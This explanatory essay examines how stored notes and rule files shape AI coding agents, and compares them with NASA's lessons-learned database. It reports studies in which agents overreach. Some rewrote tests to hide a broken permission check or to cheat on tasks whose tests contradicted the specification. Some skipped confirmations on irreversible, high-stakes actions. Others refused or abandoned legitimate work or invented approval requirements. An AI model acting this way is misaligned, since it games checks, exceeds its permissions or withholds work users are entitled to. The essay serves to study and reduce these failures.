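A language model judged 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved every time without notes, and traced 52% of them to a note the agent had followed. The note was wrong in 70 of these cases. In 41 it was valid but didn't apply, in 45 the agent misused it, and in 28 a better note was available. According to one wrong note, a household task involving a lamp is finished once the object is beside the lit lamp, but the run that the note came from contradicted this. The failures came from several memory systems that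 also learn from successes, so these results cover more than failure notes.

### How notes mislead coding agents

The best evidence from real software projects comes from Chen and colleagues, who took 344 programming tasks from twelve Python projects and matched each with earlier tasks from the same project. For each of the 344 tasks, Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first worked through the earlier tasks in chronological order while one of five memory systems recorded notes. It then attempted the task itself three times, with no further changes to the notes.

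On the 133 tasks that the agent often failed, notes raised the success rate from 35.3% to an average of 39.9% when all the earlier tasks were related to the new one, and to 38.8% when the history also contained unrelated tasks, as a real project's does. On a sample of 50 tasks that the agent usually solved, the success rate was 94.0% without notes, 94.9% with notes from a related history, and 93.5% with notes from a mixed one. If that sample is typical, the agent solved about 2.3 more tasks per hundred overall with notes from a related history, and about one more with notes from a mixed history. Both estimates are rough because the changes on the sample amount to less than half a task out of 50.

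Unrelated history hardly reduced the number of tasks that the agent solved only with notes. It mostly increased the number of failures that notes caused, from 2.5% to 3.7% of comparisons on tasks the agent usually solved. Chen and colleagues then read failed runs on 76 tasks that the agent had always solved without notes, and found 115 failures in which a note had visibly shaped the bad decision. The most common error was applying an old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage, often after the agent had correctly identified the file to change. In other cases, the note's assumptions didn't fit the new task, the agent changed more than the task required, or it persisted with an edit despite evidence against it.

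*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test by removing every note that came from the benchmark under evaluation. An agent fixing bugs in large projects, for instance, could use notes from programming contests and machine-learning exercises but not from other bug fixes. The notes came from both successes and failures. With GPT-5-mini, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 52.3% to 56.0% on average over six benchmarks. Part of that average gain is fragile, because the 8.3-point rise on one benchmark looks like a single extra task solved out of twelve.

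The agents seldom reused an algorithm. Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as inspecting the code first, making small edits and running a quick test. But notes about checking the work sometimes led the agent to trust its own superficial test and overlook the requirements. Ordinary rule files often tell the agent to check its work, so they could have the same effect. Agents also followed notes from tasks that were only superficially similar, and in one case carried a routine for writing files in the language R into a C++ project.

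### What favours generalisation

A lesson from a failure helps most on new tasks where the cause of the original failure recurs. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes notes drawn from 16 tasks, screened on 12 others and tested on 86 unseen ones. The notes raised success by 9 to 17 points, but only where the unseen tasks still contained the kind of failure that the notes repaired. The groups of tasks being compared also differ in other ways, though the result is what one would expect. *Sentry* (2026) used 50 tasks for learning and 50 different ones for testing. When lessons about failures were always loaded, they did more harm on tasks where the failure didn't arise than good on tasks where it did. The same lessons worked better when the agent saw them only after something had gone wrong.

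Studies agree less on how abstract the notes should be. Kim and colleagues compared four formats and found that short general insights worked best and raw records of commands worst. To separate abstraction from format, they then asked a model to guess the original task from each insight. The insights whose origin was hardest to guess had a small advantage, with an average score of 53.4% on three benchmarks against 52.3% for the easiest. *STRATA* (2026) argues that concrete procedures transfer more strongly than abstract advice because an agent can execute them, and that this also makes them dangerous. In one of its tests, an agent retrieved a procedure for the opposite goal, followed it exactly and received the penalty score of −100 on a task that an agent without memory could solve. Concrete notes probably suit near-repeats of earlier tasks and abstract notes suit more distant ones, but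 this is an inference from comparing the studies.

Positive examples helped in most of these experiments, but it is less clear whether to combine them with failures. The combination worked best for Lee and colleagues, while Zhao and colleagues generally got larger gains from successes alone. Tan and colleagues found that the best single type of note for DeepSeek was a reusable workflow from a successful run, which scored 53.37. By analogy, the note about `reset-db` should improve if it also includes the right procedure, which is to check which database is connected and run the script only on a disposable one. None of these experiments tested a human-written prohibition with and without such an example.

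Lee and colleagues ran the one direct test of whether keeping the evidence with a lesson helps. Over eight sets of tasks, they gave two agents the same insights but let only one open the original runs. That agent averaged 90.2, against 87.0 for the other, and its regression was 4.5% against 6.5%. However, it was also told to check doubtful notes, and the other agent was not. It did better even in runs where it never opened a source, and it reported relying on fewer notes in those runs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from treating notes with suspicion, which would be much easier to arrange than an archive of every run.

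## When a note is applied beyond the case it came from

A note can be right about the incident behind it and still cause a failure elsewhere. The agent that carried a file-writing routine from R into a C++ project may well have had a correct note, but the note's scope, meaning the situations in which its lesson is warranted, did not include the new project.

### Three sets of situations

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with three sets of situations. For a note m written from a session history H, sc(H) is the set of situations in which the lesson from that history is warranted, sc(m) is the set the note covers as written, and scπ(m) is the set in which a particular agent, π, acts on the note. An action is unwarranted if its situation is in scπ(m) but not in sc(H). If that situation is in sc(m), the error was made in writing the note too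 broadly, and the agent followed it as written. If it is outside sc(m) too, the error was made in reading the note, because the agent applied it more broadly than its wording allowed.

In the paper's minimal example, acting without asking is right in one context, c₀, and harmful in every other, where the agent should check first. A full note records the action and its context, (act, c₀), while a shortened note keeps only the action, (act, ·). An agent that follows notes exactly does no harm with the full note. With the shortened one, it acts without asking in every context, so its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that a new task x comes from some other context. If nine tasks in ten are clean-ups like the original and the tenth changes a payment system, the agent does harm in one task out of ten.

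Most failure notes forbid something, so applying one too broadly can block legitimate work. The ban on `reset-db` has lost the condition that the database is live, so it also blocks work on disposable databases, which lies outside sc(H). Yet it doesn't cover running a renamed copy of the script on live data, which lies inside sc(H). Liang and colleagues define only the first error, overreach, but a short note can easily have both.

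In practice, nobody can look up the scope, sc(H). Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by testing agents on tasks that are plainly outside the scope. A developer who has only one incident to work from has to infer the scope from the diagnosis, so blaming the unchecked connection instead of the script also changes where the lesson applies.

### Notes from users hurt by lenient feedback

In each experiment by Liang and colleagues, a model goes through a scripted session in which some preference or procedure is appropriate, and writes a note about it. The researchers then load the note into a fresh session with a different task and compare the model's behaviour with its behaviour without memory. They tested five Claude models and, in less detail, GPT-5.6.

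The notes closest to failure notes were based on messages from users who had been hurt by lenient feedback. One user had failed an exam after nobody pointed out the gaps in their work, and was tired of being reassured instead of corrected. Each model wrote ten notes from such messages. One of Opus 4.7's notes included the line "Rigor over reassurance" and an instruction for future sessions to flag every leap or unstated assumption.

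The models then reviewed 40 arguments with no logical flaw. Without memory, they claimed to find a flaw in at most 4% of cases. With the notes, the rate was 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8, and rose sharply for Sonnet 4.6. One of the arguments proposed serving existing and new customers together instead of choosing between them. Opus 4.7 praised this for avoiding a false dichotomy when it had no note, but called it a straw man when it had one. The notes also lowered grades on good olympiad proofs, by up to a fifth of a grade on a four-grade scale. When the user's poem was the better of two, Opus 4.7 picked it 24% of the time with the notes, down from 55% without them.

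Scope may not be the whole explanation. Some of these users had asked for harsh criticism of their arguments, so they arguably wanted a strict review, though they had not asked for invented flaws. The test set is also small, and GPT-5.6 shifted only slightly. Still, a correction for missing errors produced many false alarms, which is what one would fear from a failure note. Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect. With those notes, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem 55% of the time, up from 21%.

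An agent can also overreact to its own failure within a single task. When an agent's context fills up, many systems have it write a summary and continue from that. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave agents tasks with an exact list of permissions and compared their summaries with the list. In one run, the system rejected an agent's request to publish to a target that didn't exist. The agent then wrote in its summary that it needed explicit approval to publish the release notes, although the list allowed this without approval. The agent that continued from this summary asked for confirmation in all four reruns.

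When Chu replaced the sentence in that case with neutral filler, the successor still asked every time. It stopped asking only when Chu replaced the sentence with the true permission. Across 37 such summaries, the filler reduced runs with a confirmation request only from 126 to 119 out of 148, a difference that chance could easily explain. So deleting an overbroad restriction may not be enough if the rest of the text still suggests it. Such restrictions were rare, however. In a later set of runs, Chu confirmed them in 1.2% of the summaries from one small open model and 2.4% from another.

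### Permission notes and test repairs

Liang and colleagues found the largest effects from notes that did not come from failures. Those notes matter here because an agent writes and reads them the same way it does failure notes.

The permission notes came from sessions in which a user asked for a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old TODO file, and told the agent not to bother when it asked for confirmation. After one such session, Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The researchers combined 20 chores with six ways of waiving confirmation, then tested the notes on 300 simulated high-stakes tasks. Some tasks required the agent to ask the user before acting, and in others it was supposed to run an optional check. The system prompt included an instruction to be careful with irreversible actions.

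Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. In one task, a configuration would send about $1.2 million of payments to an unverified account. Sonnet 4.6 questioned the account in all ten runs without the note, but applied the configuration without comment in all ten runs with it. Notes from coding chores did about as much damage in everyday matters, such as cancelling a care visit, as in coding.

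The test-repair notes came from sessions in which updating the test was the right repair, because the code had been changed deliberately and the test still checked for the old behaviour. The code was read-only. After ten sessions, a typical note was to change the test whenever it conflicted with the code. The researchers then gave the agent 50 broken safeguards with correct tests. One was a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. With notes, the five Claude models hid this defect in 33 of 60 runs, and in 30 of those the rewritten test required that an unknown user be able to delete things. Without memory, they hid it in none of 15 runs.

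The table gives rates for five models, each tested with no memory, with a raw transcript of the earlier sessions, and with its own note. The unsafe action rate is an average over the 200 tasks in which the agent should have asked the user. The hidden defect rate is the share of runs in which the edited test no longer caught the broken safeguard.

| Model | Unsafe actions, no memory | Transcript | Note | Hidden defects, no memory | Transcript | Note |
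|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |

The test-repair notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification. An agent can pass only by cheating, and the instructions forbid changing the tests. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, Opus 4.7's by 19 percentage points, Sonnet 5's by 16 and Sonnet 4.6's by 4. Fable 5's rose only from 18% to 19%, but these figures count runs that hit the message limit as honest. Among finished runs, its rate rose from 22% to 34%. Using a stronger model is therefore not guaranteed to prevent the problem, although Fable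 5 was the most resistant of the five models in both this test and the permission tests.

These experiments can't show how often such harm happens in ordinary use, because the researchers built the tasks to lie outside each note's scope and loaded every note automatically. Failure notes may also cause different errors from permission notes, since a note that adds caution is more likely to cause false alarms and refusals than reckless payments. But a failure note that records a workaround, such as "if this check fails, skip it", removes a safeguard just as the permission notes did.

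### Faults in writing and in reading

Nakayashiki's experiment on bad luck couldn't separate a badly written lesson from a badly applied one. Liang and colleagues can partly do so, because a transcript contains the whole history. With transcripts, sc(m) equals sc(H) by definition, so any unwarranted action comes from how the model read the transcript, and this explains Sonnet 4.6's 33.4%.

The way the notes were written was clearly also at fault. A model rated 599 permission notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. It rated 93.0% of them broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average.

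Writing narrower notes may not be enough to prevent this. Notes in the lower three levels still led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for those at the top. GPT-5.6 wrote standing rules in only 15% of its permission notes, yet its notes affected its behaviour on unrelated tasks in most of the settings tested. One Opus 4.7 note included the words "Still fine to do a quick pre-action safety check silently", but with that note loaded, the agent removed an access-control step from a storage system as its first action in all ten runs. The short, imperative form of a note may matter as much as the missing condition, though nobody has varied the two separately.

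An agent can recognise that a note doesn't fit a task and later apply it anyway. In one run on ImpossibleBench, Opus 4.8 first observed that the task was about Django, a web framework, and "not the small repo pattern in my memory notes". It left the test alone and submitted a solution. After the system rejected the solution, Opus decided that the task matched the pattern in its notes exactly and rewrote the test.

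### Replacing a fixed value with a parameter

Sometimes the lost condition is a value that changes from task to task. One example is the puzzle game in which Claude Opus 5 carried the direction of a control from level four into level five, where it was reversed. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* reports that in two of the three runs, the agent then rewrote its script to make the direction a parameter, a value it had to supply each time. When the direction reversed again at level six, the agent in both runs tried each value and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, the agent only corrected the stored value, so it carried the wrong direction into level six and had to change it back.

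Three runs of one game are weak evidence, but the mechanism is easy to follow. Correcting the value in a note fixes only one case, while replacing it with a parameter makes the agent find the right value each time. This works only if the agent can test the possibilities with little effort or risk. Trying both directions in a game takes a few moves. Running a command on a database to see whether it is live is risky, but the agent can read the connection settings instead.

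The repair appeared only in the agent's scripts. In its written notes, the agent restated the direction as a fact for each level in all three runs and never recorded that it had to be checked every time. A plain-language note can tell the agent to check, though. "Look up which database is connected" works like a parameter, whereas "the database is live" is a stored value that will go stale.

### Writing down when a note applies

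Several recent systems store each lesson with the conditions under which it applies. In an example from *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026), a query meant to find people aged at least 18 uses "greater than 18" and leaves out the 18-year-olds. The system tests the corrected query on the same data, then saves the correction with the condition that the request must include the boundary value. Without that condition, the correction could be wrongly applied to a nearly identical request for people strictly above 18. The full system raised success by an average of 12.6 percentage points across 12 benchmarks with one model. The stored conditions are only one possible cause, because the system also tests every correction and trains a selector to choose among them.

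When a note does harm, its maintainer has to decide whether to rewrite the rule or limit its use. Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, automate this decision for teams of agents. Their system replays a task once with only that note and once with no notes. If the note made things worse in a situation outside its stated conditions, the system leaves the rule alone and adds an exception. For example, a rule for repairing code may be sound but useless when the fault is in the testing environment. If the note made things worse within its stated conditions, the system looks for a specific defect, edits the rule, and tests the edit on earlier tasks. With a small open model, the method beat the best competing system by 0.5 to 4.3 points on average, a modest gain given all the replays.

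*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) has the most complete format for a rule, with up to five fields. The table shows the paper's example, from an agent that changed a failing test instead of fixing the bug, and how the note about `reset-db` might look in the same format.

| Field | What it records | Dai and Wang's example | The `reset-db` note |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | The situation that triggers the rule | The task requires a fix to the source code, and a test exposes the bug | A task involves clearing or rebuilding a database |
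| DoNot | The action to avoid | Change the test to get past the failure | Run `reset-db`, or any script that does the same, on a live or unidentified database |
| Unless | Circumstances that permit the action | The task explicitly asks for a correction to the test | The user explicitly asks to empty that live database |
| Instead | The smallest safe alternative | Fix the code and rerun the test | Look up the connection and switch to a disposable database |
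| ApplyAt | The stage of work | Changing the project and validating it | Before any command that deletes data |

The five-field version permits the script on a disposable database and still covers a renamed copy. It is also several times longer than the original line.

Dai and Wang distilled 461 recorded failures into 15 such rules and tested them on 100 held-out tasks. Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without. Every task contained one trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file that the agent might invent. Reviewers counted a run as abnormal if the agent went beyond the task, damaged something, or reported results it didn't have.

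| Outcome (share of 300 runs) | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Trap handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work done | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Fully successful | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Abnormal behaviour fell sharply, and a larger share of runs fully succeeded. But agents began to refuse or abandon legitimate work in almost a fifth of runs, even though the rules included exceptions and safe alternatives. This fits the finding that agents apply permission notes beyond their original cases even when the notes are narrowly worded. Careful wording may reduce this overreach, but evidently doesn't prevent it.

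The experiment did not test the format directly, because no group of agents received the same 15 lessons as bare prohibitions. The reviewers could also tell which runs had used the rules. Every task contained a trap, so cautious rules had more chances to help than they would in ordinary work.

Better prompts for the note-writer may help too. Chu traced many of the invented restrictions to a vague line in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with a sentence about where requirements come from cut the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. Requests for necessary approvals hardly changed. This remedy has the cleanest test of those discussed here, but the test covers summaries by small models within one task. Liang and colleagues suggest recording who gave a permission and on what occasion, and asking the user before taking an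 irreversible action based on a remembered preference, but they haven't tested either suggestion.

### Giving the reason

A list of conditions covers only the cases its writer thought of. An agent that knows why a rule exists could work out the other cases. For example, if it knows that `reset-db` once emptied the live database because the settings pointed there, it might infer that running `reset-db` on a disposable database is safe and that running `fresh-db` may not be.

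In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for giving reasons. Rules often don't allow for a situation that comes up, and following them rigidly then leads to bad results. Their example is a rule always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. A model that learns to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't serve the person may conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs, and that trait could affect everything else it does. Askell and colleagues therefore expect good judgement plus a few well-understood rules to generalise better than "unexplained constraints". Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles, and when Anthropic announced the new one, it gave the need to explain as the reason for the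 change.

Both the argument and the best evidence for it concern training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to do something unethical, such as sabotaging a rival system. The rate of such misconduct in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and its reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. However, a line in a rule file doesn't change a model's parameters as training does. No controlled experiment has compared the same failure note with and without its reason.

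Some of the test-repair notes included a reason, but that didn't always keep them from being misapplied. In one Opus 4.7 note, the reason was that the code was always read-only and should count as the source of truth. That was a fair inference from the ten sessions behind the note, but read-only code can still be wrong. The agent used this reason to justify rewriting the test for the broken permission check, even as it remarked that the code looked like a security bug. A reason that doesn't state when it holds can be applied as widely as a rule with no reason, and may make the mistake look better justified.

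Askell and colleagues also accept that firm rules are sometimes better, for instance when mistakes are so harmful that predictability matters most, or when there is reason to doubt the model's judgement. Emptying a live database is harmful enough to justify a firm rule. A developer could sensibly keep a flat ban for live data, preferably an enforced one, and give the agent a note that explains its reasoning for the disposable copies.

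## Getting the right lesson to the right task: NASA's database and agent retrieval

Even a well-written failure note is useless if the agent doesn't see it during a task it applies to. NASA had the same problem with its Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS), which began on paper in 1992 and became an online database in 1994. Two sets of auditors, ten years apart, asked project managers how useful they found it.

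### How NASA's database worked

After NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999, members of Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) whether the agency was applying its lessons. GAO's *NASA* (2002) reports that a lesson had to be significant, factually correct and applicable to enter the database. Applicable meant that it pointed to a specific design, process or decision that would prevent failures or reinforce a success. Project managers submitted lessons, and one of NASA's regional centres usually reviewed them before the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance made a final check. The reviewers screened for relevance and for sensitive or proprietary information.

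An approved lesson stayed in the database indefinitely, and nobody checked later whether it was still current. By 2002 the database held more than 900 lessons, on subjects from programme management to the technical causes of failures. NASA told managers to consult the lessons before major milestones, but managers had to search for the relevant ones. One official said going through the database took about two weeks. One project sorted every lesson into a matrix by discipline, so that each specialist team could review its own share. The office that ran the system counted visits and searches, but not how often projects applied a lesson.

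GAO's main example of an unheeded lesson is the Mars Polar Lander. After the Mars Observer spacecraft failed, NASA concluded that spacecraft should transmit data about their condition during critical events. The lander's design nevertheless ruled out such transmissions during descent. When the lander disappeared in December 1999, investigators could conclude only that a false touchdown signal had probably shut down the engines too early. The data would have helped explain the loss, though it would not have prevented it. GAO calls the omission a decision, and NASA's own reviews blamed the Mars failures partly on tight budgets and schedules. The designers may therefore have known the lesson and chosen not to follow it, in which case a better database would have made no difference.

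### What managers told the auditors

GAO surveyed all 192 of NASA's programme and project managers in June and July 2001 for its *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001), and 115 completed the questionnaire. Of these, 27% did not know LLIS existed. Another 58% said they could not get the right lessons at the right time, and 53% found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time. Only 17.5%, or about 20 people, had applied a lesson they found through LLIS.

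The 58% were judging all of NASA's arrangements for sharing lessons, not just the database. Their complaint is also worded more mildly on the original survey slide, as getting the right lessons "infrequently". But in their explanations, managers did identify problems with the database. One wrote that it was hard to "weed through all the irrelevant lessons to get to the few 'jewels'". Others were reluctant to submit their own failures for fear of looking like poor managers.

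Most managers learned lessons from engineering reviews, briefings and conversations with colleagues. These worked well within a programme or centre, but managers knew less about lessons from other centres, which the Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS) was supposed to provide. By October 2002 the database included NASA's entry *Lessons Learned Not Being Inputted Into Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS) Database* (2002).

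Ten years later, NASA's Office of Inspector General found much the same. Its *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of 28 science and space-flight projects launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Sixteen had used LLIS, but only six described it as useful. One manager found nothing useful in the database, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box". Twelve managers had contributed lessons.

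Eight of NASA's ten centres did not fully comply with the agency's policy on lessons. Six did not cross-reference lessons to their engineering standards, where an engineer might have come across one without searching for it. LLIS cost $782,000 in the 2011 financial year, and the money had little to do with the number of lessons. Over three years, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five. (Some of Glenn's money paid for knowledge-sharing across the whole agency.)

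NASA had also relaxed its requirements. Until 2007, managers had to supply lessons throughout a project, for example at major milestones. After that, they had to supply them only when the project closed. Many projects last for years and change managers, so a lesson from the design phase could easily be lost before anyone had to write it down. In 2009 the Chief Engineer, whose office oversaw LLIS, urged teams to record lessons as soon as they finished a major piece of work, but by his own account this brought no measurable improvement.

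The Chief Engineer accepted the auditors' recommendations and promised to appoint a Chief Knowledge Officer, but defended the spending. He said the benefits of sharing lessons were hard to quantify, and that the monthly usage figures showed LLIS was a worthwhile investment. The Inspector General had good reason to remain sceptical. Ten of the sixteen managers who had used the database said it hadn't helped them, but the usage figures would still have included their visits.

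### What NASA has done since

NASA created the new post and rewrote its policy. Hoffman (2014), in *The Governance of Knowledge at NASA*, describes the new policy as federated rather than mandated from the top. NASA revised it again in its *Knowledge Policy for Programs and Projects* (2019). Projects must now have a plan for managing knowledge, and NASA's *Developing a Knowledge Management (KM) Plan* (2018) concedes that many had treated lessons as a "perfunctory check-off activity". The Chief Knowledge Officer also took on a twice-yearly review of knowledge critical to safety and mission success, drawing on mishap findings, project reviews, LLIS submissions and other sources.

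LLIS is still NASA's main way of collecting and sharing lessons. Users can now register their interests, and NASA automatically notifies them when a new lesson matches. This helps people who would never search, but the notice may arrive years before they need the lesson. More recently, the Kennedy Space Center's Chief Knowledge Officer presented *Ideas for Applying Artificial Intelligence to NASA Lessons Learned*. It is unclear whether managers now find the right lesson more often than they did in 2001 or 2012.

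### Delivering a lesson at the moment of decision

NASA's trouble was typical. In their survey *Intelligent lessons learned systems*, Weber, David Aha and Irma Becerra-Fernandez (2001) found that lessons-learned software did little to spread knowledge. They blamed the lessons' free-text format and the systems' separation from the work they were supposed to improve. In an earlier paper on military databases, *Active Case-Based Reasoning for Lessons Delivery Systems*, Weber, Aha and colleagues (2000) wrote that a search-it-yourself database depends on users having time to search, knowing where to look, knowing how to use the software, and interpreting what they find correctly. From interviews with officers and staff, they concluded that potential users thought most of these databases useless.

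In *Bridging the Lesson Distribution Gap*, Aha, Weber and colleagues discuss three remedies. An organisation can rewrite its standard procedures to include the lesson, as the US Army does, but some lessons are exceptions that don't fit a general procedure. It can e-mail lessons to people, but the recipients must remember them when the right situation comes up. Or it can build lessons into the software people use to make decisions, as Aha and colleagues did in 2001 for a program that plans civilian evacuations.

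Their system stores each lesson with the task it concerns and the conditions under which it applies. As the planner breaks the evacuation into smaller tasks, the program compares the current task and conditions with those of every lesson. If the match is close enough, the program displays the lesson, and the planner can accept or ignore its suggestion. In an example from the earlier paper, a planner chooses a commercial airfield as a staging base. The program then displays a lesson that military flights can overload civilian air traffic controllers, and suggests adding a task to bring in military controllers.

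Aha and colleagues tested the system with a simulated user instead of real planners. They took 11 lessons from a Navy collection, produced plans for 100 random starting situations with and without the lessons, and ran each plan ten times through a program that estimated its results. With lessons, the average evacuation took 32 hours and 48 minutes instead of 39 hours and 50 minutes. Casualties among evacuees fell from 11.5% to 8.7%, and among friendly forces from 9.4% to 6.6%.

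This is weak evidence for delivering lessons at the moment of decision. The study compared automatic delivery only with having no lessons, so it can't show that automatic delivery works better than a search. Aha and colleagues planned a comparison with keyword search using real people. They used the available lessons to build the program that scored the plans, which gave plans that followed those lessons an advantage. Even so, the reduction in evacuation time was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

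The idea still looks sound, and two of its practical obstacles are smaller for AI agents. The 2001 system worked only for decisions made inside a suitable program, but an agent already does all its work through a program. Somebody also had to write out each lesson's conditions in a form that software could match, whereas a language model can compare a situation with a lesson written in ordinary prose.

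### Always-loaded and on-demand notes

An agent's developer faces a similar choice between loading a note in every session and having the agent retrieve it on demand. Loading it every time ensures that it is in the agent's context, but it takes up room in every session, and long files have measurable drawbacks. An on-demand note takes up almost no room until it is retrieved, but something has to recognise when the agent needs it.

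| Delivery | What brings the note into context | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Always-loaded | The session starts | The note is a distraction in most sessions |
| On-demand, agent's choice | The agent reads an index and opens a file | The agent sees no reason to look |
| On-demand, automatic search | A program compares the task with stored notes | The program misses a relevant note or picks one that only looks relevant |
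| On-demand, triggered by an action | The agent opens a certain file or tries a certain command | The same danger arises in a form the trigger doesn't cover |

Suppose the warning about `reset-db` matters in one session out of 50, and the agent finds it nine times out of ten when it matters. On-demand delivery then fails in one session out of 500. That would be acceptable for a note about code formatting, because a reviewer can fix the formatting in a minute. But if a team runs 100 sessions a day, the agent would miss the database warning about once every five days. It wouldn't run the script every time it missed the warning, but a single deletion would do enough damage to justify an extra line in every session.

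Nine out of ten may also be too optimistic for this kind of note. In the invented accident, the agent believes it is clearing stale test data, so it has no reason to look for warnings about live databases. An automatic search may do no better if it uses only the user's request to fix a failing test. A person searching NASA's database would have had the same difficulty, because people search for problems they already suspect.

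Showing the note when the agent attempts a particular action avoids this difficulty. A program that inspects commands could stop `reset-db` and show the agent the note and the instruction to check the connection. Aha and colleagues built something similar for evacuation planners, but it did not block the action. A trigger that looks only for the name `reset-db` would still miss the renamed script, so it should cover every command that can empty a table. In the *Sentry* experiment, lessons worked better when the agent saw them only after something had gone wrong, but a lesson meant to prevent a deletion has to appear before the command runs.

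### OpenAI's short index

The best-known account of moving from always-loaded to on-demand notes is OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026). It describes how a small team built a software product with Codex, the company's coding agent, without writing any code by hand. The agents produced about a million lines of code in five months. The team started with one big AGENTS.md file but later abandoned it.

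Lopopolo gives four reasons. The file took up context that the agent needed for the task and the code. With so much marked as important, the agent could no longer tell what mattered. The file turned into "a graveyard of stale rules" that people stopped maintaining. It was also hard to check automatically whether a single block of text was complete and up to date.

The team cut AGENTS.md to about 100 lines and made it a table of contents for a folder of documents on subjects such as design, security and reliability. The agent opens the ones it needs. Automated checks test whether the documents are up to date and correctly linked. Another agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

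When written guidance isn't enough, the team turns the rule into an automated check on the code. The engineers write these checks themselves, so they can put instructions for fixing the problem in the error message. The agent gets the lesson while it is working on the relevant code, without having to open a document, and the message takes up context only when the agent breaks the rule.

Lopopolo reports no measurements, so we don't know how often agents broke rules under the old file or how often they now fail to open the right document. The team also changed its tools, code structure and checks during the same months, so any improvement can't be credited to the short index alone. The documents contain plans and descriptions of the software as well as any failure notes, and a description may be easier to find than a warning. An agent about to change the login system has an obvious reason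 to open the document on security, but less reason to open a list of past accidents.

### How far the comparison with NASA goes

OpenAI's old file and NASA's database delivered their contents in opposite ways but drew some of the same complaints. In both, useful items were hard to pick out from the rest, and old ones stayed because nobody was responsible for removing them. A short index with on-demand documents solves the first problem for OpenAI's agents, but it brings back the risk, familiar to NASA, that the reader never opens the right document. The regular checks address the second problem, and NASA had nothing like them in 2002.

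A missed note is probably a greater loss to an agent than an unread lesson was to an experienced NASA manager. A manager who never opened LLIS could still hear about an old failure from a colleague or at an engineering review. An agent has no such fallback, because anything it can't access in its context "effectively doesn't exist", as Lopopolo puts it.

Irrelevant lessons are also more dangerous for agents than for NASA's managers. For a manager, sifting through useless lessons mainly wasted time. The experiments on scope showed that agents often act on a note in situations where it doesn't apply. NASA's auditors could reasonably treat wider distribution as an improvement, but a developer who loads every note into every session may prevent some failures and cause others.

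Two weeks of reading is a serious obstacle for an engineer, but an agent can go through a folder of notes in minutes. A developer could have a separate agent read all the notes before a risky task and pass on only those that apply. This would keep the working agent's context short, but the separate agent could still pick the wrong notes.

Developers can also measure whether a note made a difference, which NASA could not do with its lessons, by rerunning the same task with and without the note. An agent's log records which notes it opened, but the log alone, like the monthly usage figures, doesn't show whether the agent then ignored or misapplied them.

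An index also works only while it stays short. If Claude Code's MEMORY.md outgrows its loading limit, Claude Code does not load the entries past the cut-off. The failure notes those entries point to are still on disk, but the agent will not find them unless it searches the folder.

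## Why rule lists grow and rarely shrink

A rule file grows when people add instructions faster than they remove them. To find out how often that happens, *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracks individual instructions in CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and the equivalent file for GitHub's Copilot through the public histories of 1,867 GitHub repositories. Chakrabarti split every version of each file into single instructions and matched them with those in the next version, allowing for small changes in wording. This produced a record of 247,694 instruction lifetimes, showing when each instruction appeared and, if it disappeared, when.

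### Growth, rewrites and regrowth

The average file's instruction count grew by 226% over its lifetime. Excluding wholesale rewrites, files gained a net 4.7 instructions per edit. Individual instructions grew only slightly longer.

A minority of fast-growing files accounts for much of that average. The median file with more than one version grew by only about 19%, and 26.6% of repositories ended with fewer instructions than they started with. At the last recorded version, the median file held 39 instructions and one file in ten held about 131 or more.

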